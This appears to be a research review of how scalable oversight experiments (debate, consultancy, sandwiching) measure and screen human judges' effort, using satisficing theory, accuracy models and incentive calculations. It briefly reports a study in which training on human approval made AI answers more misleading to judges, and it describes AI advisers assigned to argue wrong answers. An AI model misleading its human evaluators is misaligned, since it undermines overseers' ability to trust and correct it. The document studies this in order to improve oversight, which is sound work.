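# Measuring the Effort and Attention of Human Judges in Scalable Oversight Experiments

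## What judge effort is and why oversight experiments depend on it

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check unaided. Developers train and correct AI systems partly through human ratings, and once a system knows more than its raters, the raters may reward answers that merely sound right. Researchers test possible remedies in experiments where a human participant, the judge, looks at an AI answer or argument, receives some form of help, and gives a verdict on whether the answer is right. The arrangement that supplies the help, such as a debate between two AI systems, is called a protocol. When judges reach correct verdicts more often under one protocol than under another, the experimenters credit the protocol.

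That inference holds only if the judges worked at the task. A judge who skims a debate and picks a side at random still records an answer and perhaps a confidence rating, just as a careful judge does. So a study has to measure effort, the mental work a judge chooses to put into a verdict, or ensure it some other way. Effort is hard to measure because judges also read for longer and report working hard when an item is difficult or they are confused.

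### The judge's place in the experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out a design that much later work builds on. It is based on sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters pick a task on which the AI system does better than a typical participant but worse than an expert. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the system without expert help, and experts take part only at the end, to mark the result. In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues left out the experts and used exam and reading questions with known answers, called gold labels. Experimenters score a judge's verdicts against these labels, which the judge does not see before deciding.

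This design assumes that the non-experts are trying. Bowman and colleagues describe them as "well aligned, but … missing some crucial skills or knowledge", so the gap between them and the experts should come only from a lack of knowledge, which a protocol might make up for. If some of them are not trying, the experiment measures the effects of both missing knowledge and low effort, and a protocol can raise scores just by being more engaging.

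Oversight experiments often use one of two protocols, debate or consultancy. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. The questions were about science fiction stories of about 27,700 characters, which the advisers had read but the judges had not. Judges saw only the advisers' arguments and short verified quotations, which on average revealed at most about 1.8% of the story per round. Each question's gold label was its one correct answer, which every annotator who read the story at leisure had found.

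Judges in that experiment were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar gap on claims about COVID-19, 70.1% against 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a rise from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and no gain after consultancy. Effects of ten or fifteen points matter, but uneven effort could create or erase them, as the arithmetic below shows.

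### Effort and what gets mistaken for it

A judge in the story experiment might have to decide whether a pilot abandoned his ship because he feared the crew or because he had struck a bargain with the enemy. If the judge reads both debaters, looks at six quotations, and chooses the wrong answer after seven minutes, the error could have several quite different causes.

A judge who accepts a false reading of a story in a debate may have made too little effort, for example by not comparing two quotations from the same scene that would have exposed the error together. A second judge might have compared them and still missed the contradiction because of low ability, in this case poor close reading. The item may also have been difficult, meaning that a judge of given ability who is trying is likely to get it wrong. This can happen when the debater with the true answer never produces the decisive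 passage. Michael and colleagues trace 46% of the errors in their human debates to mistakes by the honest debater.

A confused judge tries but works on the wrong problem, for example by mixing up which debater defends which answer or misreading the response scale. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, examined 72 conversations in which participants had reached the right answer although the AI's own first guess was wrong. In four of them, all counted as successes, the participant seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

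Workload is the strain a task puts on the person doing it, and it depends on both the demands of the item and the effort the person gives. A judge can finish a long debate exhausted because it contained a lot to hold in mind or because they chose to check every quotation twice, so tiredness alone is not enough to distinguish high demands from high effort.

Engagement is the concept closest to effort. An engaged judge attends to the material that bears on the verdict and uses it to decide. A judge can work hard without being engaged, for instance by reconstructing the plot from knowledge of how science fiction stories usually go, or by marking the debaters on style. Visible activity is even weaker evidence of engagement than hard work is. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how users oversee AI agents, described staying active in an exchange without reasoning about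 its content. One asked an agent to implement something, checked a few functions and carried on without reading the code. The study found no single behaviour that consistently marked good or bad oversight.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between person and task. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort* describes a family of theories in which task demands and a person's capacity set the limits of performance, and effort determines where within those limits the person ends up. On this view, effort is one input to performance, so a correct verdict is poor evidence of effort. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, a review of 25 years of experiments, also cautions against treating effort and performance as interchangeable. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* distinguishes the effort a task required from the effort a person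 chose to invest, which everyday speech conflates. A judge asked "how much effort did that take?" can truthfully answer about either. *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance* also distinguishes investing effort from feeling that a task is effortful. These often go together in studies of workload but diverge in studies of mental fatigue.

A formula in recent work on human checking shows why the separation matters. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a lower bound on the chance that a person carries out a check correctly as

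reliability = f(effort, expertise) × exp(−load / r(expertise)),

where f and r never fall as their inputs increase, and load is how much a person must read and keep in mind for the check. They offer it as an illustration, with no data fitted to it. Still, anyone who sees only that reliability has dropped cannot say whether effort fell, load rose or the reviewer knew less, and each calls for a different remedy.

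### Satisficing

Survey researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people often settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one, and he called this satisficing. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied the idea to survey respondents, who must "expend a great deal of cognitive effort for little apparent reward". Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, turned it into a general theory.

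The theory starts from the four stages of answering a survey question described in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988). A respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs, combines them into a judgement, and reports that judgement in the form the survey requires. The judge in the story experiment does something similar, but retrieves mostly from the page. The judge works out what the question about the pilot means, finds the arguments and quotations that bear on it, weighs them, and converts the result into a choice or a probability.

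In weak satisficing, a person goes through all four stages, but carelessly. Survey respondents pick the first acceptable option on a list, or agree with whatever statement they are shown. A judge might accept the first debater's reading because it seems coherent, then read the second debater only for tone. In strong satisficing, a person skips one or more stages. In the extreme case, which Krosnick called mental coin-flipping, the judge clicks an answer without using the debate.

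Three conditions make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Krosnick expected them to multiply. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, write his proposal as

p(satisficing) = a₁(difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)].

On this account a hard question does little damage to a capable, keen respondent and a great deal to a weak, bored one.

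Roberts and colleagues then reviewed 141 studies published between 1987 and 2015. Difficulty had a significant effect on signs of poor answering in 58 of the 78 studies that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64. There was less support for the claim that the causes multiply. Of the 64 studies that looked at more than one kind of cause and could have tested for interactions, half reported any. Roberts and colleagues also complain, fairly, that researchers who find no effect tend to conclude that nobody in their sample was satisficing, when they might have concluded that the theory was wrong. Overall, there is decent support for the three causes as separate influences, but not for the exact formula. Nearly all this evidence comes from surveys, where many questions have no correct answer, so applying it to judges is a mild extrapolation.

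Difficulty is one of the causes of low effort, which is a problem for oversight research. Hard items lower accuracy directly, because people who try can still get them wrong, and also lower effort, because trying takes more work. Educational testing has the same pattern. Some test takers guess rapidly, answering too fast to have worked on the question. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026) summarises research finding that harder items tend to draw more rapid guessing and that abler test takers do less of it. Oversight experimenters choose hard items on purpose and recruit people who lack the relevant knowledge, so two of Krosnick's three conditions are part of the design and only motivation is left to adjust.

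Low effort can also change a study's conclusion. Krosnick and Alwin looked at a 1980 survey in which respondents rated how important 13 qualities were in a child. Almost a tenth gave all 13 the same rating. When the researchers removed the people who distinguished least among the qualities, the correlation between valuing self-direction and valuing conformity went from −0.12 to as much as −0.47, so two values that looked nearly unrelated in the full sample now looked opposed. Some of that shift may be an artifact of the exclusion, since removing people who rate everything alike pushes correlations in a negative direction.

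### What low effort does to accuracy

A simple model shows how this plays out in an oversight experiment. Sort the verdicts into engaged ones and the rest. Let e be the share that are engaged, a the accuracy of the engaged verdicts, and g the accuracy of the others. Out of N verdicts, e·N are engaged and a fraction a of these are right; (1 − e)·N are not engaged and a fraction g of these are right. Add the correct verdicts and divide by N:

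observed accuracy = e·a + (1 − e)·g.

Educational testers use an equation of the same form, the effort-moderated model of Steven Wise and Christine DeMars. *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* presents a version with a variable that is 1 or 0 for each response. The probability of a correct answer depends on ability when the variable is 1 and is fixed at chance when it is 0. Chance is one divided by the number of options, or 0.5 when there are two.

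Observed accuracy is lower than engaged accuracy by (1 − e)(a − g). This gap grows with the share of disengaged verdicts (1 − e) and with the difference between engaged accuracy and guessing accuracy (a − g). Welling and colleagues report both patterns from studies of test scores. The table shows the calculation for three cases.

| Case | Condition | e | a | g | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
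| Equal disengagement | Better protocol | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| | Worse protocol | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Better protocol tires its judges | Better protocol | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| | Worse protocol | 1.0 | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |
| Disengaged judges copy a good AI | All engaged | 1.0 | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |
| | All disengaged | 0.0 | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When both protocols lose the same share of judges to guessing, the true gap of 15 points shrinks to 12. In general, the gap is multiplied by e. The better protocol still scores higher, and if verdicts are independent, an experimenter can detect the smaller gap with the same power by paying for about 1.8 times as many.

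More data does not help in the second case, where the better protocol requires more effort from its judges, 40% of their verdicts become guesses, and its 15-point advantage falls to one point. If the engaged share dropped below about 57%, the worse protocol would score higher. This is plausible because protocols differ in how much people have to read, and Zhang and colleagues point out that when a reviewer has a fixed amount of effort, each extra check leaves less for the others.

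Uneven effort can create a difference between protocols as easily as it can hide one. Michael and colleagues observed judge accuracy of 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every debate judge was engaged and that engaged judges were 84% accurate under both protocols. Consultancy accuracy would still be 74% if 29% of consultancy verdicts were coin flips. The debates were only 68% as long as the consultancies, so any fatigue would probably have lowered accuracy more in consultancy. The accuracy figures alone cannot rule out uneven effort as the explanation.

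In the third case, disengagement can raise accuracy. A disengaged judge can defer instead of guessing, which means adopting the AI's answer without evaluating it, and g is then the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 75% of the time and engaged judges are right 70% of the time, each judge who defers raises the expected average. Similarly, according to *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*, weaker test takers can sometimes do better by guessing quickly than by working diligently.

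In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants questioned an AI system that answered three out of four questions correctly. Afterwards they were correct 71% of the time, and 69% in the group that had not first read arguments for both answers. They would have scored 75% by always copying the AI. Yet they had worked at the task, spending a median of about seven minutes per question. A study that used accuracy to identify the most conscientious judges would therefore have favored anyone who copied the AI.

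The accuracy a judge can get by deferring to the AI depends on the protocol. In the consultancy protocol of Michael and colleagues, the adviser is wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always believes it scores 50% and is easy to spot. If the AI chooses which answer to defend, the same judge is as accurate as the AI. A comparison between two such protocols can therefore reflect differences in g as well as in e and a. Splitting items by whether the AI was right helps somewhat. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that one form of AI assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The paper interprets this as overreliance, but copying every answer would have lowered accuracy on the second set, so pure deference can explain at most some of the verdicts.

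The model treats engagement as all or nothing, although a weak satisficer is partly engaged. It also treats a as a fixed property of the protocol. If judges give up mainly on the hard items, as satisficing theory predicts, the remaining engaged verdicts are disproportionately about easy ones, and their accuracy overstates how well the protocol works. Even without these complications, the model has three unknowns and only one observed number. An accuracy of 0.71 could come from a strong protocol with many guessers, a mediocre one with none, or a useless one whose judges mostly copy a fairly good AI. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, makes the same point about human sign-off, which is that a record of only accept or reject can't distinguish an examined approval from a rubber stamp. Estimating e therefore requires information beyond the verdicts.

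### What a valid measure of effort must do

Krosnick and Alwin conceded that they had no "clearcut approach to determining whether a respondent is satisficing", and nobody has since found a measure that works everywhere. But we can still tell from the problem what such a measure would have to do.

A measure of judge effort must change as effort does, for example when an experimenter gives judges a good reason to work harder or tells some of them to rush. It should also reflect effort more than talent. *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* notes that an index based on response times agreed with test takers' own reports of effort and was distinct from their SAT scores.

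A measure of effort must also stay the same when only difficulty changes. Self-ratings may not meet this requirement. In an experiment with a simulation game for emergency response, *Measuring Cognitive Load Using In-Game Metrics of a Serious Simulation Game* found that players rated their effort much higher on hard levels than on easy ones, by 0.87 on a standardised scale, although the experimenters had changed only the difficulty. The players may really have worked harder on the hard levels, in which case their ratings were correct, but satisficing theory predicts that people do less when items are harder. A convincing test has to vary effort and difficulty separately, because a measure that rises with difficulty could be tracking either one.

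Finally, the measure must mean the same thing under every protocol in the comparison, a property psychometricians call measurement invariance. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises this issue about the human ratings used to train AI systems, where "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. It points out that consistency checks alone cannot detect the problem, because each rater may be consistent about a different thing. An effort measure can fail in the same way. Suppose a careful reading takes six minutes in a debate, with two advisers to follow, and four minutes in a consultancy. A five-minute cut-off would then consistently pass the careful debate judge and flag the equally careful consultancy judge.

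## How published oversight experiments have screened their judges

Few oversight researchers have measured judges' effort and corrected for it. Most have tried to ensure effort in advance by testing recruits, paying for correct verdicts or controlling how long judges spend on the task, and many have removed judges who seemed careless. These choices determine which judges a study's accuracy figures cover.

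The early experiments drew their judges from different places. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The judges chose between two answers to a question about a story, with an argument for each answer and only 90 seconds to look at the story. A follow-up that added rebuttals, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired judges through Upwork, a site for freelancers. Bowman and colleagues left recruitment, training and pay to a data-labelling company, Surge AI. Michael and colleagues employed 19 people at New York University as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from the debate team and six members of the research team.

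*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) ran similar story debates with AI debaters and found its judges through Pareto, an annotation company that recruits by referral. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training an AI system on human approval makes its wrong answers more convincing. Upwork freelancers judged the system's answers about stories, and engineering and computer science students judged its programs.

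The three later studies are the one by Recchia and colleagues, the COVID-19 experiment that Rahman and colleagues describe in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), and a debate experiment with 400 judges by Liu and colleagues (2026). The table lists the main rules in all nine studies.

| Study | Judges and selection | Pay, bonus and feedback | Time or length rule | Removed |
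|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Ten, through Surge AI | At least $20 an hour, no accuracy bonus; answer shown after each question | Five minutes on story questions | Two, for scoring too high unaided |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 194 of the 249 workers who passed a reading test (400 took it) | $0.15 a task plus $0.40 if right; answer shown after each task | 90 seconds with the story, 30 more to answer | 6.2% barred from further tasks for failing attention checks |
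| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 32 of 144 applicants | Bonus between −$0.60 and +$0.60, depending on confidence | Five minutes a verdict | The 16 less accurate in a pilot |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees, mostly debaters | Hourly pay whatever the score; leaderboard and feedback | No limit; small score penalty for each extra round | None |
| Khan and colleagues | 30, through Pareto | No feedback after training | Three rounds, at most 900 words | Nine, on agreement and quality of explanations |
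| Wen and colleagues | 45 for stories, 20 for programs | $1.50 or $3 a story question; $1 to $9 a program | Three minutes; ten minutes | Ten from each group, for low accuracy, blind agreement, cheating or carelessness |
| Recchia and colleagues | – | Bonus that depended on an AI imitating the judge | Average of at least two minutes a question | Replaced judges below that average |
| Rahman and colleagues | Chosen partly for thoughtful engagement | – | – | – |
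| Liu and colleagues | 400 | – | Minimum viewing time for each turn | 31, for reading above 400 words a minute or failing a story check |

Readers usually can't tell how including the removed judges would have changed the results. Khan et al. and Wen et al. dropped people after training, so those people never judged the test questions. Bowman et al. report the unaided scores of the two people they dropped, but not their scores with AI help. The single-turn study by Parrish et al. comes closest to an unfiltered result, because it barred workers only from later tasks. It relied on combining three verdicts per question to dilute the effect of those workers' earlier verdicts.

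### Choosing judges

For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues offered a screening test only to workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. The test had ten questions on five short passages, and the 249 workers who scored above 90% passed. A separate group of judges for the pilot rounds had taken a longer test, with 15 questions on a 3,500-word passage and a threshold of 85%. Of the 140 workers who took it, 77 passed.

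Tests like these mainly measure ability. They show that a worker can read closely when admission to paid work depends on it, but not whether the same worker will still do so on the fiftieth story. So the experimenters also made about a tenth of the tasks catch trials, a kind of attention check that paired the wrong answer with an argument or quotation from an unrelated question. Anyone who scored below 60% after at least five catch trials in one condition lost access to the work. This rule was lenient, since a worker who always guessed at random would reach the first review after roughly 50 tasks and have an even chance of passing it. Still, the median worker who reached that review got 88.9% of the catch trials right, which is hard to do by guessing.

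The two-turn study screened its judges much more strictly. Parrish and colleagues graded applicants on two short pieces of writing, favoured teachers, writers and lawyers over programmers and doctors, and then kept the more accurate half of the 32 they hired, so that one applicant in nine judged the main experiment.

Accuracy in a pilot depends on ability, effort and luck, and luck may have played a large part. In the single-turn study, the correlations between workers' accuracy in different conditions ranged from 0.15 to 0.43. Even at 0.43, accuracy in one condition accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. If all 32 freelancers had been equally able and careful, 16 would still have ranked in the top half by chance.

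Khan and colleagues kept the judges who agreed with one another and wrote good explanations. They did not use the correct answers to choose judges, because a method meant for questions nobody can check shouldn't depend on an answer key. Low agreement can expose guessing. If two judges are each right 88% of the time and err independently, they agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%, of two-option questions, while a judge who guesses at random agrees with any other judge on only 50%. But judges do not err independently. Those who are misled by the same quotation agree with each other, and so do those who always believe a consultant. Reading their explanations should catch some of these cases, though it also favours people who write well.

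Wen and colleagues screened their judges by looking at how they worked during ten practice items. They removed story judges with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the AI argued. They also removed half the students, including some who had submitted reports that read like ChatGPT's and others who had tested a program with input in the wrong format and then declared the program wrong. These are unusually direct signs of low effort because the experimenters could see what the judges had done, but reading the work takes time.

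Rahman and colleagues chose debate judges partly for thoughtful engagement. Experimenters want this quality in judges, but it is difficult to select for without affecting the outcome. Many people have firm opinions about COVID-19 claims, and someone who considers an opposing argument carefully will probably seem more thoughtful than someone who dismisses it and be easier for a good debate to correct. The experiment therefore measured debate's ten-point advantage among people selected partly for a trait that debate depends on.

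Bowman and colleagues instead removed their two best performers. One scored 84% unaided on exam questions where the other four participants averaged 57%, and the other scored 89% on story questions where the rest averaged 49%. Both beat the AI system on their own, so keeping them would have broken the assumption that the judges know less than the system they oversee. Bowman and colleagues couldn't entirely rule out cheating, but they thought the two were simply very good at trivia and speed-reading.

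The remaining judges gained an average of 18 points from the AI's help on exam questions and 28 on stories. If the excluded judge in each group had gained nothing, the averages over all five would have been about 15 and 23, so the exclusions probably account for only part of the measured benefit.

### What judges earn by trying

Several experimenters paid for correct verdicts. The accuracy model from the previous section gives a quick way to check such a scheme. If each correct verdict earns a bonus b, an engaged judge expects b·a and a disengaged one expects b·g, so the reward for engaging is

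b(a − g).

In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues chose a low base rate and a generous bonus to discourage guessing. They estimated earnings for a worker who was right 65% of the time. That worker would average 41 cents a task, and someone guessing at random would average 35. The difference of six cents, or $0.40 × (0.65 − 0.50), is the reward for about a minute of careful reading. A worker who guessed in ten seconds would earn several times more per hour for as long as the tasks lasted. The threat of being barred was probably a better reason to work than the bonus.

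By the same calculation, Wen and colleagues gave their judges a weaker incentive to work. A correct verdict on a story question paid $1.50 more than a wrong one, but the judges were right at most 59% of the time even before the AI system had its approval training. Three minutes of work therefore earned them at most about 14 cents more than guessing. After one version of the training, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. For programs, a judge who guessed at random and claimed complete certainty could expect $5, compared with $6.60 for one who was right 70% of the time and claimed the same certainty. Wen and colleagues had deliberately made "unsure" unattractive, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities.

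These examples point to a general problem with using accuracy bonuses when comparing protocols. The same bonus can produce different amounts of effort in the two arms of an experiment, because a protocol that helps its judges raises a, and with it the reward for paying attention. If a protocol helps nobody, careful judges earn no more than careless ones.

Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour and tried to motivate them with a leaderboard. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who declared 50% at the start and stopped immediately would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates between humans and −1.24 in human consultancies, so the average consultancy judge would have scored higher by giving up at once. There is little sign that judges acted on this incentive, since they stayed for an average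 of four rounds in consultancy and only 2.7 in debate.

The two-turn study shows that payments can change how readily judges answer. Parrish and colleagues let judges abstain, but the judges answered with more confidence than the bonuses justified. In a survey, some explained that they disliked looking indecisive or thought the task was to pick an answer. The experimenters then changed the bonuses so that answering paid off only above 75% confidence instead of 60%, and reminded judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong. On first verdicts without arguments, abstentions rose from 8% to 23%. Accuracy on the questions judges did answer didn't change significantly, so the payments had no clear effect on how well they worked out the answers.

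The new scheme also paid judges fairly well for doing nothing. The experimenters projected that a judge who abstained on all 200 verdicts would earn $40 in bonuses, while one who answered all of them and was right 75% of the time would earn at most $44. A careful judge could earn more by abstaining selectively.

Recchia and colleagues tested an incentive more directly and found that telling judges about a bonus had no effect. The test was too weak to show that the judges were already working as hard as they could, or that money doesn't improve oversight, because the bonus depended on an AI imitating the judge. It would motivate a judge only if they believed that spending a few more minutes on the current question would change what the imitator did, and that this change would eventually increase their pay. That connection was remote, and a judge could reasonably have doubted it existed, whereas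 it would have been obvious if judges had been paid for each correct verdict.

Recchia and colleagues replaced judges who averaged under two minutes a question, which further limited the effect the bonus could have on measured accuracy. If the bonus had led a few people not to rush, it might have reduced the number of replacements without changing the accuracy of the final groups.

A plain accuracy bonus would not have solved the problem either. Judges in that study would have scored higher by copying the AI, so b(a − g) is negative when g is the accuracy of copying. A better test would be to pay judges for correct verdicts on questions where copying doesn't help, for instance by making the AI wrong half the time, and to compare a large bonus with a small one before removing any judges.

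### Limits and floors on time

Most of the early time rules were upper limits meant to keep the judge ignorant of the full text. A judge with 90 seconds and a 5,000-word story had to depend on the arguments and quotations. In their pilot, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy, which was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. In the main experiment, the median worker answered after 54 to 69 seconds, depending on the condition, and workers who took longer on average were no more accurate.

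For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues set the time limit by timing the 16 best pilot judges, first with unlimited time on the arguments and then with up to five minutes on the story. A quarter of first verdicts took longer than 101 seconds, and a quarter of verdicts with the story took longer than 195 seconds. These two times add up to just under five minutes, which became the limit for each verdict. The procedure is sensible, but the times come from the best half of an already selected group, and slower readers might have needed more.

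A tight time limit also makes time nearly useless as evidence of effort. Wen and colleagues were right to worry that their judges might have worked less on outputs from the trained AI system, which would explain the extra mistakes. On story questions, they compared average times and found that judges used the full three minutes with both versions. But when all judges use the full time allowed, their times can't reveal a difference in effort.

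Wen and colleagues' evidence on programs is better. Judges spent 558 seconds on the trained system's programs and 540 on the original's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained system's. Test counts are more convincing evidence of engagement than time spent, because they show what the judge did with the program. A drop in effort is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise in errors from 31.3% to 45.7%. The results give less support to the stronger claim that judges were trying harder, because the trained system's programs were also harder to read, and unreadable code takes longer to check at any level of effort.

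Bowman and colleagues had every participant answer 100 questions with the AI's help and then another 100 without it. They point out that anything participants learned along the way would have raised the unaided scores and made the AI's help look less valuable. Boredom would have lowered effort in the second hundred and made the help look more valuable. Accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves of the assisted work, which is somewhat reassuring, but participants had no accuracy bonus to keep them trying on the unaided questions. Bowman and colleagues believed that everyone had made a serious effort, citing the several pages of questions and comments that each participant sent them.

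Recent experimenters have worried more about judges who spend too little time. Recchia and colleagues applied their two-minute rule to each judge's average time per question, so it detects people who rush consistently but misses those who give up partway. Someone who spends ten minutes on the first question and 30 seconds on each of the next five still averages slightly more than two minutes.

Recchia and colleagues also found, in their reanalysis of Bowman and colleagues' data, that longer conversations with the AI went with lower accuracy on factual questions. This may be because people keep asking when they are stuck, so harder questions lead to longer conversations. If easy questions take four turns and are answered correctly 90% of the time, while hard ones take 14 turns and are answered correctly 60% of the time, longer conversations will go with more errors even if every extra turn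 improves the judge's chances on that question. Some judges may also have talked themselves into mistakes, since Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that the AI made confidently. The correlation isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but under either one it would be a bad idea to select judges by the length of their conversations.

Liu and colleagues required judges to keep each debate turn on screen for a minimum time. They also excluded 31 of their 400 judges for reading faster than 400 words a minute or failing a check on the story. A forced wait removes the incentive to click through quickly, because judges can't finish any sooner. It doesn't ensure that they read, though, since a judge who looks at a phone until the button appears will still record an acceptable time.

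The main result was an 8.6-point shift toward the manipulated side. The exclusions are too few to explain it. If the 8.6 points cover only the 369 judges who remained, and the 31 excluded judges had not shifted at all, the shift across all 400 would be 7.9 points.

Speaking order made a bigger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time under one order and 41% under the other, a gap of 22 points. Judges may have been making little effort, giving more weight to whatever they read first or last instead of comparing the arguments. But careful judges could produce the same gap if the last speaker made a point that nobody had a chance to answer. Both kinds of judge would satisfy the viewing-time rule, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. With a gap this large, an imbalance in speaking order between conditions could easily produce an effect larger than the 8.6 points under study,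 so debate experiments need to balance the order.

### Lapses among screened judges

Screened judges still made careless mistakes. Michael and colleagues reviewed the transcripts of sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled each with one or more causes. The judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of these debates and 20% of these consultancies. Khan and colleagues did the same for their selected judges and attributed 25% of the wrong verdicts in debate and 11% of those in consultancy partly to inattentiveness.

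Inattention seems more common in debate on these figures, but debates also produced fewer wrong verdicts. Across all sessions, inattention contributed to an error in about 6% of debates and 5% of consultancies in the study by Michael and colleagues, and in 3% and 2% in the study by Khan and colleagues. The true rates must be higher, since a judge who misses the main argument can still pick the right answer by luck.

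These labels help test a possibility raised in the previous section, that uneven effort caused the entire ten-point gap between debate and consultancy in Michael and colleagues' experiment. That would require 29% of consultancy verdicts to be random guesses. Half of those guesses would be wrong, and the wrong guesses would make up more than half of all consultancy errors, but the researchers attributed only 20% of the errors to inattentiveness. So uneven effort probably doesn't explain the whole gap. This isn't decisive, because the most common label for wrong consultancies was that the judge couldn't extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and that label could also cover a judge who didn't bother to ask good questions.

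In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of judging another round discouraged judges from continuing, which their scoring did not account for. Even judges from a university debate team, who had a leaderboard and regular feedback sessions, sometimes stopped early.

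The single-turn study had a less obvious lapse. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers told Parrish and colleagues that they had ignored the arguments, either from the beginning or after finding them misleading. Many of them may still have worked hard, searching the story and reading the quotations. But the study was testing the arguments, and neither the qualification test nor the bonus required workers to use them. Workers who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them, so the neglect doesn't seem to explain why debate failed to help. An experimenter would still want to know about it before interpreting that failure.

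### The cost of selecting keen judges

There is a good argument for choosing motivated judges, since an experiment can't show whether debate works if nobody reads the debate. Selection is one way to get the willing non-experts that sandwiching assumes. It also makes a real difference between protocols easier to detect, because fewer of the verdicts are noise. This seems to me the right choice for an early study that asks whether a protocol can help anyone at all, as long as the study limits its conclusion to judges who try.

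Results from selected judges are harder to apply to the people who rate AI output for a living. Khan and colleagues' selected judges were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy. If 30% of ordinary raters' verdicts were coin flips under both protocols, and the rest were as accurate as those of the selected judges, accuracy would fall to about 77% and 70%, and the advantage of debate would shrink from ten percentage points to seven.

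Ordinary raters might also disengage more from one protocol than from the other. Three quarters of the 16 judges surveyed by Khan and colleagues said debates were easier to judge than consultancies. If ordinary raters therefore stayed engaged for 80% of their verdicts in debate but only 60% in consultancy, the accuracy gap between the protocols would grow to almost 14 points. Selecting keen judges can therefore understate or overstate a protocol's practical value, and a study that includes only keen judges cannot show which has happened.

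Wen and colleagues measured how often people approve wrong answers, after removing people who approved everything. Among the 35 remaining story judges, the rate of approving wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training. If all ten of the people removed had approved everything, and had been kept and judged an equal share, the rate would have risen from about 54% to 73%. The screened sample shows the effect of the training more clearly, with a rise of 24 points instead of 19, but it also makes human approval look considerably more reliable than it would have with everyone included.

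Screening judges on accuracy or writing selects for ability as well as effort. Able judges may need a protocol less, as Bowman and colleagues' two excluded participants probably did, or they may be the only ones who can follow it. To learn how far a result extends, an experimenter could give some of the same questions, under the same protocols, to a random sample of the people who failed the screening, and report their accuracy separately. Khan and colleagues would have had to keep nine more judges to do this.

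## Measuring and interpreting the time judges spend

Browser-based experiments can log how long each verdict takes without asking the judge anything, so time is usually the first evidence of effort a researcher looks at. A very short time is fairly good evidence that a judge skipped some of the material. Long times are much harder to interpret, because the judge may have been careful, confused or distracted.

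### What to record

The simplest measure is time on task, the time from when an item appears to when the judge gives a verdict, whatever the judge does in between. The clock should start once the page has loaded and pause while the judge waits for a human debater to type the next argument. If judges can return to an earlier item, the experimenter has to add up the time from each visit, as Welling and colleagues did with page times from a German reading test. In a debate with several turns, each turn is worth timing separately, because a judge who spends four minutes on the first speech and five seconds on the reply can have the same total as one who reads both.

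The point at which timing ends can also matter. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) timed 1,854 American adults who compared pairs of invented social media posts, and took the first click as the moment of decision. Someone might click before they have finished thinking, so Davidson repeated the analysis with the last click and got consistent results. Other studies could easily copy this check.

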